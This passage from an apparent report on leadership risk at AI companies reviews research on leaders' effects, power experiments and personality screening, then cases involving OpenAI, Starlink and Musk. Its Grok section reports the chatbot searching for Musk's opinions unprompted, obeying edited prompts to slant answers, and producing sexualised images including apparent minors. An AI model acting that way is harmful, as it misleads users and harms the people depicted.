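Berry and Fowler's estimate of the average effect was also about 1.5 points a year. They found no evidence of an effect in the 35 countries that had always been democracies. For the 29 that had always been autocracies, the estimate was about 2 points, though chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about 5% of the time. The evidence was stronger for the 89 countries that had switched between the two systems.

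In *Leader Value Added* (2020), Easterly and Pennings reached a different conclusion about autocrats. They estimated the contribution of every national leader since 1950 to economic growth and found that leaders of non-democratic countries were no more likely than democratic ones to have a statistically significant effect. Growth is more erratic in autocracies for many reasons, so autocrats can seem more important than they are. Jones and Olken partly allowed for this by comparing each death with other years in the same country, but splitting 57 deaths between autocrats and democratic leaders leaves few in each group. The evidence that national leaders matter is therefore stronger than the evidence that autocrats matter more than democratic leaders.

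If the contrast is real, it may be because parliaments and courts stop democratic leaders from doing what they want, or because elections produce leaders who are much alike. Berry and Fowler point out that their method cannot distinguish between these explanations. The same uncertainty applies to companies, where it affects the choice between stronger boards and more careful hiring.

### Assassins who missed

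In November 1939, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. Jones and Olken's *Hit or Miss?* (2009) uses near misses like this to compare countries where an assassination attempt killed the leader with countries where the leader survived. The comparison is fair because, although countries where assassins attack the leader are unusual, whether the leader dies in an attack depends a lot on luck.

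"Hit or Miss?", a 2009 paper by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, identified 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. After a successful attempt on an autocrat, the country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy than after a failed one. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions. The results for war were mixed, with some signs that assassinations made small conflicts worse and large ones shorter.

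Some of the 13 points may reflect harm done by failed attempts, since an autocrat who survives has a reason to crack down. Still, this result bears more directly on power concentration than any finding about growth. It suggests that some autocracies depended on one man, and that his successor could not or did not want to keep all of his power.

### Personalist rule and war

Autocrats differ widely in how much they personally control. In a personalist regime, one person controls appointments and policy, instead of a party or an army. In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz developed a measure of personal control based on eight yes-or-no questions, which they answered for every year of every dictatorship from 1946 to 2010.

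Half of the questions are about civilian politics. They cover whether high office depends on loyalty to the dictator, whether he created his own party, whether he chooses its executive committee, and whether that committee merely approves his decisions. The rest are about force: whether he personally controls the security services, promotes officers for loyalty or because they belong to his own group, keeps armed units outside the army's chain of command, and imprisons or kills officers without a fair trial. A statistical model turns the answers into a score between 0 and 1 for each year, so the scores can show a dictator gradually taking over a regime that began as a committee.

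A researcher could ask versions of the civilian questions about a company, such as whether the chief executive picks the directors and whether they ever reject the executive's proposals. The military questions have no obvious corporate equivalent, which is one reason to be careful about comparing chief executives with dictators.

In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks studied which autocracies start international conflicts. She classified them by whether other members of the elite could punish the leader and whether the regime was civilian or military. Civilian regimes with a powerful party elite started military disputes about as rarely as democracies. Military juntas and personalist regimes started more, whether the personalist ruler was a soldier or a civilian.

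She argues that a ruler whom nobody can remove has less to fear from losing a war. People who fight their way to such a position also tend to be ambitious and to think that force works, and their advisers are afraid to contradict them. Iraq's army chief of staff later said he learned of the 1990 invasion of Kuwait only after it had happened.

Weeks compared kinds of regime, so her results are better evidence about weak checks than about any particular ruler. Dangerous neighbours could also explain part of the pattern, since they might make a country both more likely to accept a strongman and more likely to fight. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died naturally, but wars are so rare that even a large effect might not have shown up in a sample of 57 deaths.

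### Managers who change companies

Companies offer much more data than countries, but the results are less consistent. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed about 500 senior managers who had worked for at least two large American companies between 1969 and 1999, spending three years or more at each. Researchers can't separate a manager's habits from his company's unless he moves. If he runs up debt at one company and again at the next, the habit is more likely to be his.

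Bertrand and Schoar first modelled companies' decisions using the company, the year and the company's finances. Adding the identities of the managers raised the share of variation that the model explained by more than four percentage points on average. For acquisitions, adding chief executives alone raised it from 25% to 28%, and adding all the managers raised it to 36%, mostly because of division heads and chief operating officers. Managers in the top quarter seemed to increase a company's return on assets by about three percentage points, and those in the bottom quarter seemed to reduce it by about as much.

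Bertrand and Schoar also checked whether the changes had started before the manager arrived. When they treated each manager as if he had joined his second company three years earlier than he did, the resemblance between his two companies almost disappeared. But companies do not hire managers at random, and Bertrand and Schoar said they were not trying to estimate a causal effect.

In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) studied chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to the company's situation. Company policies changed no more than usual afterwards. They changed a lot when the departure was related to the company's situation, especially if the board had many possible successors to choose from. Fee and colleagues think this is because boards anticipate how a candidate will run the company, which would mean that new chief executives do affect policy, but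 in ways the directors wanted. They also found no sign that managers took a style with them to their next employer.

A decade later, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) challenged the method further in *Revisiting managerial "style"*. They tried to repeat Bertrand and Schoar's work and generally got weaker results. They then assigned managers at random to companies where those managers had never worked. The invented careers showed "style" about as strongly as the real ones, so it is hard to put much weight on the original figures.

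Fee and colleagues' explanation depends on a board that can choose a different direction for the company. At SpaceX and Meta, the chief executive elects most or all of the directors, so there may be nobody else to make that choice.

### How much of a good record is luck?

Even if chief executives made no difference and each company's profits varied randomly and independently from year to year, some executives would have better averages than others. If each served for five years, their identities would appear to explain about a fifth of the variation in profits. For n years in office, the share would be about 1/n.

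In 2014, the management researcher Markus Fitza applied this kind of reasoning to the results of the 1,500 largest American companies from 1993 to 2012 (Carrier Management, 2015). He concluded that luck could account for more than 70% of the influence usually credited to chief executives, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The 'CEO effect' overblown, researcher says*. Most chief executives are not in the job long enough for good and bad luck to even out.

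Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance*, replied that Fitza's method greatly overstated the role of chance and that a different statistical model gave a much larger CEO effect. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that the new model did not support a large CEO effect under more realistic assumptions about chance.

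One such assumption is that luck persists from one year to the next. A company with a popular product will probably have several good years in a row, which will make whoever is in charge look talented. Berry and Fowler use the mayors of large American cities to show how badly this can mislead. When they shuffled the mayors' terms at random, the shuffled mayors still appeared to explain 61% of the variation in local employment, although they could not have caused any of it.

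Their own method accounts for lasting luck, because such luck affects the real and the shuffled histories equally. They applied it to nearly 600 large American companies from 1970 onwards and looked at nine outcomes, including profitability, investment and debt. Only one, the amount of cash a company held, gave a statistically significant result. Nine independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 37% of the time.

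The method can detect leaders who matter, as it showed clear effects for coaches in American football, basketball, baseball and ice hockey. But Berry and Fowler admit that it would often miss an effect that accounted for only 5% of the variation, and that good hiring could make chief executives so similar that replacing one with another changes little. Their result therefore doesn't mean that a company would do equally well under a randomly chosen member of the public.

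This argument about luck also affects a finding that otherwise fits the pattern among countries. Quigley et al. (2021) cite research by Craig Crossland and Donald Hambrick showing that chief executives had a larger effect in the United States than in Germany or Japan, where law and custom give executives less freedom. Luck should inflate the estimates in all three countries, so it would not easily explain the gap. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) suggest that American chief executives have also become more important over time, rather than just receiving more attention. Lasting luck is a more serious problem for this finding, because companies' fortunes may have become less steady over the same decades.

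### Chief executives in hospital

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) matched Denmark's records of everyone's hospital stays with the accounts of 12,753 companies from 1996 to 2012. A ten-day stay by the chief executive reduced operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average level. Illness keeps people away from work for much longer than they are in hospital. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital in a year missed 39 days of work on average, compared with seven for those who were not hospitalised.

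A failing business might make its chief executive ill, so the economists repeated the analysis using only illnesses that doctors do not link to stress. They also repeated it using only the deadliest diseases, because people do not delay treatment for those until work is quiet. The results were similar both times. Illness among other senior managers had about half the effect. In a 2010 version of the paper, which used deaths instead of illness, Bennedsen and colleagues found that profitability fell after the death of a chief executive or a member of their family, but not after the death of a board member.

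The effects were large in family firms and in companies with no board, as one would expect if leaders matter more where checks are weaker. However, these companies are very different from OpenAI. INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches, describes them as small and medium-sized, and the chief executive of a company with 20 employees may also be its main salesman.

Bennedsen and colleagues found that a chief executive's ten days in hospital can damage a company's profits, while Berry and Fowler found that one chief executive does about as well as another. Both can be true, because Bennedsen and colleagues compared the same company with and without its chief executive, rather than comparing chief executives with each other. An aeroplane similarly needs a pilot, though most airline pilots would land it equally well. The hospital data therefore cannot measure how much risk a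 particular executive adds, which depends on who else would have had the job.

In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024) study how share prices react when chief executives die, which reflects how investors compare the dead executive with the likely successor. Prices often rose, especially when the chief executive was old, and the reactions predicted how the company performed afterwards. Jenter and colleagues conclude that chief executives are important but that many reduce the value of their companies. If so, the boards of those companies had kept chief executives whom investors thought the company would be better off without.

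### Powerful chief executives and extreme results

In judging the risk of disaster, the spread of outcomes under chief executives may matter more than their average effect. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), predicted that companies would have more variable results if one person made the decisions. They counted a chief executive as more powerful if he had founded the company, also held the other top titles, or was the only insider on the board. Stock returns were more variable at companies with more powerful chief executives.

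The reasoning is that a group tends to compromise. Suppose each person's judgement of how much risk to take is right on average, with a standard deviation of one unit. A chief executive who decides alone will take at least two units too much risk about 2.3% of the time. If four people judge independently and adopt their average, the standard deviation halves, and an error that large happens only about 0.003% of the time. The average decision is the same in both cases, but the group makes such errors about 700 times less often.

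The risk depends heavily on how independent the four people's judgements are. If the chief executive chose the other three and their judgements have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and with his, the risk is about 0.6%, a quarter of the risk when he decides alone.

Variable returns could have other causes. Founders often run young companies in unpredictable industries, and a board may give a chief executive more power because the business is volatile. Powerful executives may also help in a crisis. The finance researcher Zheng found that boards were less likely to dismiss them in uncertain times, and that their companies performed better without paying them more. Zheng suggests that they are more willing to share information with the board and can act more quickly. An AI company that discovered a dangerous flaw in a model already in use might need that speed.

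### From profit to catastrophe

Leaders appear to matter most where other people can do least to stop them. The evidence is fairly good for countries and patchier for companies. Leaders probably matter more at some AI developers than Berry and Fowler's results would suggest, since most large companies have a chief executive whom a board chose and can dismiss. Musk and Zuckerberg founded or took over their companies and control their own boards, so boards have done little, through hiring or supervision, to make them resemble other chief executives.

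But almost all of these studies measure growth, profits or share prices, and an executive can improve all three while risking disaster. Suppose a careful chief executive has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a reckless one has a 1% chance. After five years, about 95% of the reckless ones will have caused no disaster. If they also released models sooner and earned more, a study of profits would rank them above the careful ones. Only Weeks's work on war and the study of assassinations cover outcomes resembling the harms people fear from powerful AI, and both are about heads of state.

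The leading AI companies have also had too little turnover to study in this way. None of the six companies with such different control arrangements has permanently changed its chief executive since Pichai took over Alphabet in December 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. A few more years of results from the current leaders would not settle much either. Even in American football, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning, Berry and Fowler could not distinguish any coach's first four seasons from a lucky streak by an average coach.

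## Experiments and personality research on people with power

AI companies have changed leaders too rarely for anyone to learn much from what happened afterwards, but psychologists study people in power more directly. People who worry about individual executives usually believe either that power changes whoever holds it or that the people who seek it are unusual. Keeping a few unusual people out might be enough if they are the source of the danger, but if power changes nearly everyone, choosing a better chief executive may help only for a while, and a company needs stronger checks.

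### How researchers give people power

Khademi, Schmid Mast and Zehnder (2021) describe the usual ways of giving power to people chosen at random. Some researchers make one participant a manager and the others subordinates, while others ask people to imagine being a boss or an employee. Probably the most common method is to have people write about a time they had power over somebody, or somebody had power over them.

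In *From Power to Action* (2003), Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee gave participants roles with or without power in one experiment and asked them to recall experiences of power in others. In the first experiment, 32 students and university staff filled in a questionnaire about leadership. The researchers ignored the answers and picked managers at random. They told each manager to direct the others in building a Lego model, judge their work and divide a $15 bonus. Before building, everyone played one hand of computer blackjack, holding 16 against the dealer's 10. Players usually lose from this position, but taking a card improves their odds. Twelve of the 13 managers took a card, compared with 11 of the 19 subordinates. If one more manager had declined, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

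In the second experiment, 66 students wrote about having or lacking power and then sat at a desk where a fan blew in their faces. Of those who had written about having power, 69% moved the fan or turned it off, compared with 42% of the others.

In the third experiment, 155 business students decided how many points, up to ten, to give to a shared pool or take from one. Students who had recalled having power gave 5.4 points on average, while those who had described the previous day gave 4.1. When the choice was how much to take, the averages were 7.2 and 6.7, a gap that chance could easily explain. The clearer result was therefore that recalling power made people more generous. Galinsky and colleagues concluded that power makes people readier to act, whether the action helps or harms others. A chief executive who was readier to act might release a model too early or pay for safety tests that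 nobody had demanded.

### What leaders take when nobody can stop them

For *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly made 162 of them leaders with power over real money. A leader with one follower began with 220 points, and the follower had 190. The leader could leave this unchanged, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 more at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option of taking 150 points at a cost of 180 to their followers. All the leaders were anonymous.

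The table gives the estimated probability that a leader would take extra points at the followers' expense.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

A second study, with 240 students, had 168 leaders make 15 decisions each. Beforehand, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose taking extra, and the researchers showed everyone this result. After five rounds, 72 of the leaders received two more followers, and after ten rounds they also received the fourth option. Among leaders who had said that a responsible leader would not take extra, 47% of those whose power stayed the same kept to that standard throughout the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

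Leaders who scored high on honesty in a personality test took less at first, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of more power. That effect was stronger in leaders with more testosterone. In a follow-up study, Mead et al. (2018) found that power increased feelings of entitlement among people with high testosterone.

It is less clear that power changed anyone's character. Leaders with the fourth option could gain three times as much, so some may have found the larger sum more tempting. Leaders with three followers could take 50 points while each follower lost only 20, instead of one person losing 60, and may have felt they were hurting nobody very much. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility. However, high office also brings larger rewards and spreads the harm over more people. An executive who releases a risky model may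 earn billions while adding only slightly to the danger each member of the public faces.

The bigger difference from real companies is that nobody could catch or punish these leaders, who were about 21 years old and earned $59 on average in the second study. Chief executives have reputations to protect and must answer to courts and sometimes boards. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what people do without checks than of how a typical chief executive behaves.

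### What replications and reviews have found

Later studies have cast doubt on the writing exercise. In 2006 Galinsky and co-authors reported that people who recalled having power were worse at taking another person's point of view. A large project later repeated that experiment and found no such effect, according to FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a database of replications. Two of the 2003 experiments used the same exercise, though the project did not test them directly. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three studies whose plans the researchers had registered in advance. In two of them, standard methods of evoking power, including the writing exercise, did not make people feel significantly more powerful.

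The largest review, *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues, 2025), combined 813 samples with almost 270,000 participants and found good support for the theory that power makes people attend more to rewards, feel better and act with less inhibition. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) reports that, in this review, feelings explained more of the change in behaviour than thinking did. However, combining many studies does not remove any weakness they share, and people who act with less inhibition do not necessarily harm others.

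*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) covered 48 papers and 14,871 people, and found that giving somebody a temporary sense of power had no significant overall effect on helping, donating and cooperating. The effect did seem to depend on whether other people could see the behaviour. Power made people more helpful by 0.75 standard deviations when others could see, and less helpful by 0.37 when they could not, though the second result was just short of statistical significance. These figures come from only 10 and 13 results respectively, so they may not hold up, but they fit the selfishness of Bendahan's anonymous leaders. They also suggest that publicity restrains powerful people more than it restrains others. Outsiders can see an AI company release a model, but they usually cannot see the meeting at which the chief executive decided how long to test it.

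Power may also bring out existing differences between people. Sturm and Antonakis (2013), in *Interpersonal Power*, point out that its effects are not always bad and that it gives people more freedom to express themselves. If so, power might make a selfish person more selfish and a generous person more generous, so it would be important to know who gets it.

### Are psychopaths more likely to lead?

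Psychopathy is a personality pattern that includes a lack of remorse and empathy, often with charm, boldness and poor self-control. People have these traits to different degrees, and most people with some of them would not meet a clinical threshold.

Popular articles often say that about 4% of executives are psychopaths, compared with 1% of the general population. The figure comes from a 2010 study by Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare, who assessed 203 people at seven companies and found that eight scored above the usual threshold. The companies had picked these people for management training, so they were not a random sample of managers, let alone of chief executives. With only eight cases, the true figure for such a group could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. In 2016 newspapers reported that one in five chief executives was a psychopath, based on a study of 261 supply-chain professionals.

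*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined the results of 92 studies. People with more psychopathic traits were slightly more likely to become leaders (a correlation of about 0.07) and slightly less effective as leaders (about −0.04). Credé said there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite (Iowa State University, 2018).

A correlation of 0.07 would still make highly psychopathic people somewhat more common among top leaders than in the population. Suppose psychopathic traits and success in reaching high office both follow a bell curve, and only the most successful 1% of people become leaders. The most psychopathic 1% of the population would then make up about 1.6% of leaders. If only one person in 100,000 became a leader, that group would make up about 2.2%. These figures assume that the relationship is the same at the very top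 as lower down, where researchers have done nearly all their testing.

Landay and Harms think it unlikely that the average chief executive is a psychopath, but they worry that companies do nothing effective to screen such people out, at least among men. Women tend to be penalised for behaving in stereotypically male ways.

Chief executives rarely agree to take personality tests, so some researchers infer their traits from indirect signs. In 2007 Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick estimated the narcissism of 111 chief executives of computer companies from signs such as the size of the executive's photograph in the annual report and how often he said "I" in interviews. The more narcissistic executives made more and larger acquisitions, and their companies had more extreme results, both good and bad, but did no worse on average. Adams and colleagues likewise found more variable results at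 companies with powerful chief executives. A photograph is weak evidence of personality, though, and a press officer may have chosen it.

### Malevolent leaders, fanatics and ordinary ambition

Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that even a few leaders with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic, Machiavellian or sadistic traits would matter if each could do enough harm. They argue that such people often rise to power, and that dictators with these traits were involved in some of history's worst catastrophes. In future, such a leader might make wars more likely or use advanced AI to do permanent damage. They therefore propose screening candidates for positions of great power and developing better ways to detect malevolence, including tests that people cannot cheat.

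80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* rates work on the problem as "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities, because the organisation knows of fewer good opportunities to help. The historical evidence is hard to interpret. Psychologists did not test these dictators before they took power, and someone who already knows about a massacre may see cruelty in everything the ruler did earlier. Historians also don't usually record the cruel officials who never gained enough power to do much damage.

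Later work gives more attention to beliefs. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. It defines fanaticism by complete certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. A fanatic may be honest, loyal to friends and ready to die for the cause, so a test for psychopathy could easily miss one. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* argues that sadists and fanatics could be especially dangerous with future technology, because sadists may enjoy inflicting suffering and fanatics may think their enemies deserve it.

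Leaders can do great harm without being malevolent or fanatical. Commenters on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* debate whether "pure conquerors", who want power but have no wish to make anyone suffer, are as dangerous as leaders who are. One reply is that conquerors would be more willing to reflect and compromise. That argument is reasonable for the very worst outcomes, such as deliberate cruelty on a vast scale, but it is less reassuring about power concentration, because a well-meaning ruler can also leave people unable to refuse or reverse his decisions.

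Ordinary motives, such as wanting to beat a competitor or protect his life's work, could take an executive a long way toward concentrating power. If Cowen is right that rival AI chief executives each want to win for the world's sake, each has a reason to collect as much power as possible, and that belief would not count as a disorder on any personality test. There is also no reason to think that most of the Swiss students who took money from their followers had unusual personalities.

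### Could a personality test keep dangerous people out?

Suppose a board tests 1,000 candidates, ten of whom (1%) have severely malevolent traits. The test flags 80% of those ten and 5% of everybody else. It would flag eight malevolent people and about 50 harmless ones, so only 14% of those flagged would be malevolent. The result depends on how common the traits are and on whether candidates can cheat.

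| Assumptions | Malevolent people flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are malevolent | Share of people passed who are malevolent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% are malevolent; the test catches 80% of them | 8 | 50 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 4% are malevolent; the test catches 80% of them | 32 | 48 | 40% | 0.9% |
| 1% are malevolent; cheating means the test catches only 30% | 3 | 50 | 6% | 0.7% |

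A flag with a 14% chance of being right is far too weak a basis for accusing a sitting chief executive, but it may be good enough for choosing among many qualified candidates. The board could reject all 58 people the test flagged, which would reduce the share of malevolent people in the pool from 1% to 0.2%. This would be unfair to the roughly 50 harmless candidates rejected, but they could find other work.

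The accuracy in the first two rows is probably too high. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples with almost 44,000 people and found that narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy were all associated with misconduct at work. The traits explained a moderate amount of the misconduct, so many people with high scores behaved well and many with low scores behaved badly. Candidates for a powerful job would also have a strong reason to lie on a questionnaire. Confidential interviews with former subordinates would be harder to fake, although people with a grudge could abuse them.

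Even a perfect test for malevolence would leave most of the risk if ordinary people can also cause disasters. Suppose a malevolent chief executive has a 10% chance of causing one and any other has a 1% chance. If 1% of candidates are malevolent, the average chance is 1.09%. Excluding every malevolent candidate would lower it to 1%, a reduction of about 8%. A check that stopped half of all disastrous decisions, whoever made them, would lower it from 1.09% to about 0.55%. Screening would do more if malevolent people were much more common among candidates, or if the disasters they caused were much worse.

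Somebody must also be able to act on the result of a personality test. Regulators in some countries vet senior bankers, though mainly for competence and past conduct. A board hiring an outsider could require a test and turn down anyone who failed, but a founder who chooses the board would have to agree to take the test and to leave if he did badly.

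## Cases in which one executive's power was tested

Five recent episodes show how much an AI executive can do before somebody stops him. In one, OpenAI's directors lost confidence in Sam Altman and dismissed him, but could not make the dismissal last. Three others involve Elon Musk, and the fifth is a dispute between Anthropic and the American military.

### OpenAI, November 2023

On 16 November 2023 four OpenAI directors, Helen Toner, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, signed a document dismissing Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More of their reasons became public in 2026, when Musk's lawyers used the episode to attack Altman's honesty in court.

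Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he wrote a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Toner described a pattern in Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). She said no single incident had been decisive.

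Some of the allegations are about safety. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman told the board a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Murati testified Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had been extremely concerned that the company released ChatGPT without telling it. Zilis was not a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

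Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and attributed the dispute partly to "misunderstandings" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He said he had not been aware of some of the accusations. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

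The directors had nobody to run the company after dismissing Altman. Murati had given Sutskever much of the material for his document, but she would not defend the decision to her colleagues. Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, describes 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours while the board looked for someone else to lead the company. That Sunday the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, the company's third chief executive in three days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 750 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept, with Murati's name first.

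Most of those employees did not know that complaints from Murati had helped bring about the dismissal. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". A staff revolt can check only conduct that the staff know about, and the board had told them almost nothing. The employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

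Sutskever signed the letter too. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he testified, according to CTech. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Murati said Altman was "creating chaos" and was sometimes deceptive, yet she wanted him to stay because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Neither of them took back the criticism at the trial. They had supported Altman's return because they thought the company could not survive without him. Being seen as indispensable gave him a stronger kind of practical control than being trusted would have.

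It is still unclear how much of this Altman and Microsoft arranged. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied demanding that the board take Altman back and said he had been trying to stabilise OpenAI. Musk's lawyer called Nadella instrumental in Altman's reinstatement. In the text messages, Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected one arrangement D'Angelo was working on, and he also offered to "just walk away if that helps".

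The directors' own plans might have concentrated power further. Reuters also reports that after the dismissal they discussed a merger with Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Four people would then have put two of the leading developers under one management team.

### Starlink in Ukraine, 2022

Ukraine has depended on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, since the first days of the Russian invasion. Its digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Elon Musk for help in a public post in February 2022, and Musk switched the service on within hours. By the autumn the army was using Starlink to coordinate artillery and steer drones. The Pentagon had no contract with SpaceX for the service, so a company that Musk controlled could decide where Starlink worked.

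In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their Starlink connection and washed ashore. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that the coverage had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk later added that American sanctions kept SpaceX from serving Crimea without the government's approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from President Biden.

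Musk's account makes him seem more to have declined to join a battle than to have interfered in one. But even by that account, he received a request from a government at war and answered it himself.

Reuters reported a more serious case in July 2025. Citing three people familiar with the order, it said Musk had told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut Starlink coverage in late September 2022 in areas that included part of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. At least a hundred terminals lost service. A Ukrainian military official said the troops had tried and failed to surround Russian forces at the town of Beryslav, though Ukraine retook it some weeks later. One of the sources said Musk had worried that Ukrainian gains would provoke a nuclear attack. A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it, and Musk had written in March 2025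 that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine, however much he disagreed with the country's policy.

No documents about the order are public, so the available evidence is anonymous sources' accounts and a brief denial. If the sources are right, Musk withdrew a service that soldiers were already using, and neither SpaceX's board nor the American government did anything about it at the time.

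Governments responded mainly by making contracts. In June 2023 the Pentagon said it was buying Starlink services for Ukraine, and the New York Times reported that the deal let the Pentagon decide where several hundred new terminals would work. This made service a contractual obligation rather than a favour, at least for those terminals. Poland was already paying for many of the others. When its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said in March 2025 that Poland would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable, Musk told him to be quiet and called him a "small man".

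Finding other suppliers was difficult. Germany paid for Ukraine to use the French company Eutelsat's satellites, but in April 2025 Ukraine had fewer than 1,000 terminals on Eutelsat's network and about 50,000 on Starlink. The European Union signed contracts for its own network in December 2024 but does not expect full service until around 2030. In February 2026, when Ukraine wanted to stop Russian units using smuggled Starlink terminals, it still had to ask SpaceX, which agreed to block every terminal not on an approved list.

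### Changes to Grok, 2025 and after

Elon Musk wanted Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X, to be less "woke" than its competitors. The quickest way to change a chatbot's politics is to edit its system prompt, the written instructions it receives before every conversation. Anyone with access can do this in minutes, and the change reaches every user at once.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had recently come from OpenAI for making the change without asking. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Musk, who grew up there, had often made similar claims. xAI said that someone had altered the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m.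 It did not name the person, but it began publishing the prompts and promised that staff would review future changes.

Musk's public complaints are better evidence of his personal role. In June he called one of Grok's answers about political violence a "major fail" and said he was working on it. In July xAI added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction, apologised, and blamed a code change that had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok imitate extremist posts. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users. Later that week, after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The New York Times found that by the next day Grok was instead naming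 low birth rates, a favourite concern of Musk's.

Grok 4, released the same week, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions without being asked to. When the programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. Willison found no instruction to do this in its prompt. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and so looked for what xAI or Musk might think. The company then changed the prompt to discourage this. If xAI's explanation is right, an executive can influence a model's answers without giving an order, because the model has learned who runs the company.

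The most serious harm so far came from sexualised images and had little to do with politics. Around the end of 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had unsuccessfully sued, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. CNN reported, citing an anonymous source, that he had long been unhappy with safeguards he considered too strict.

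Governments did act in this case. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026, and British, Californian and European authorities opened investigations. X restricted the editing of pictures of real people within two weeks of the first big protests. In February, as part of an inquiry that covered Grok, French prosecutors summoned Musk himself to an interview and searched X's Paris offices, a search X called political.

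No one at xAI is on record as having stopped any of these changes before they took effect. Users found most of them afterwards, and xAI reversed the most embarrassing ones.

### Musk in the US government, 2025

Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 American elections, mostly to help Trump. On his first day back in office, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a small White House unit meant to cut spending. Trump and many others spoke of Musk as its head. But when several states sued, a White House official told the court that Musk was not a DOGE employee but a senior adviser to the president with "no actual or formal authority to make government decisions himself".

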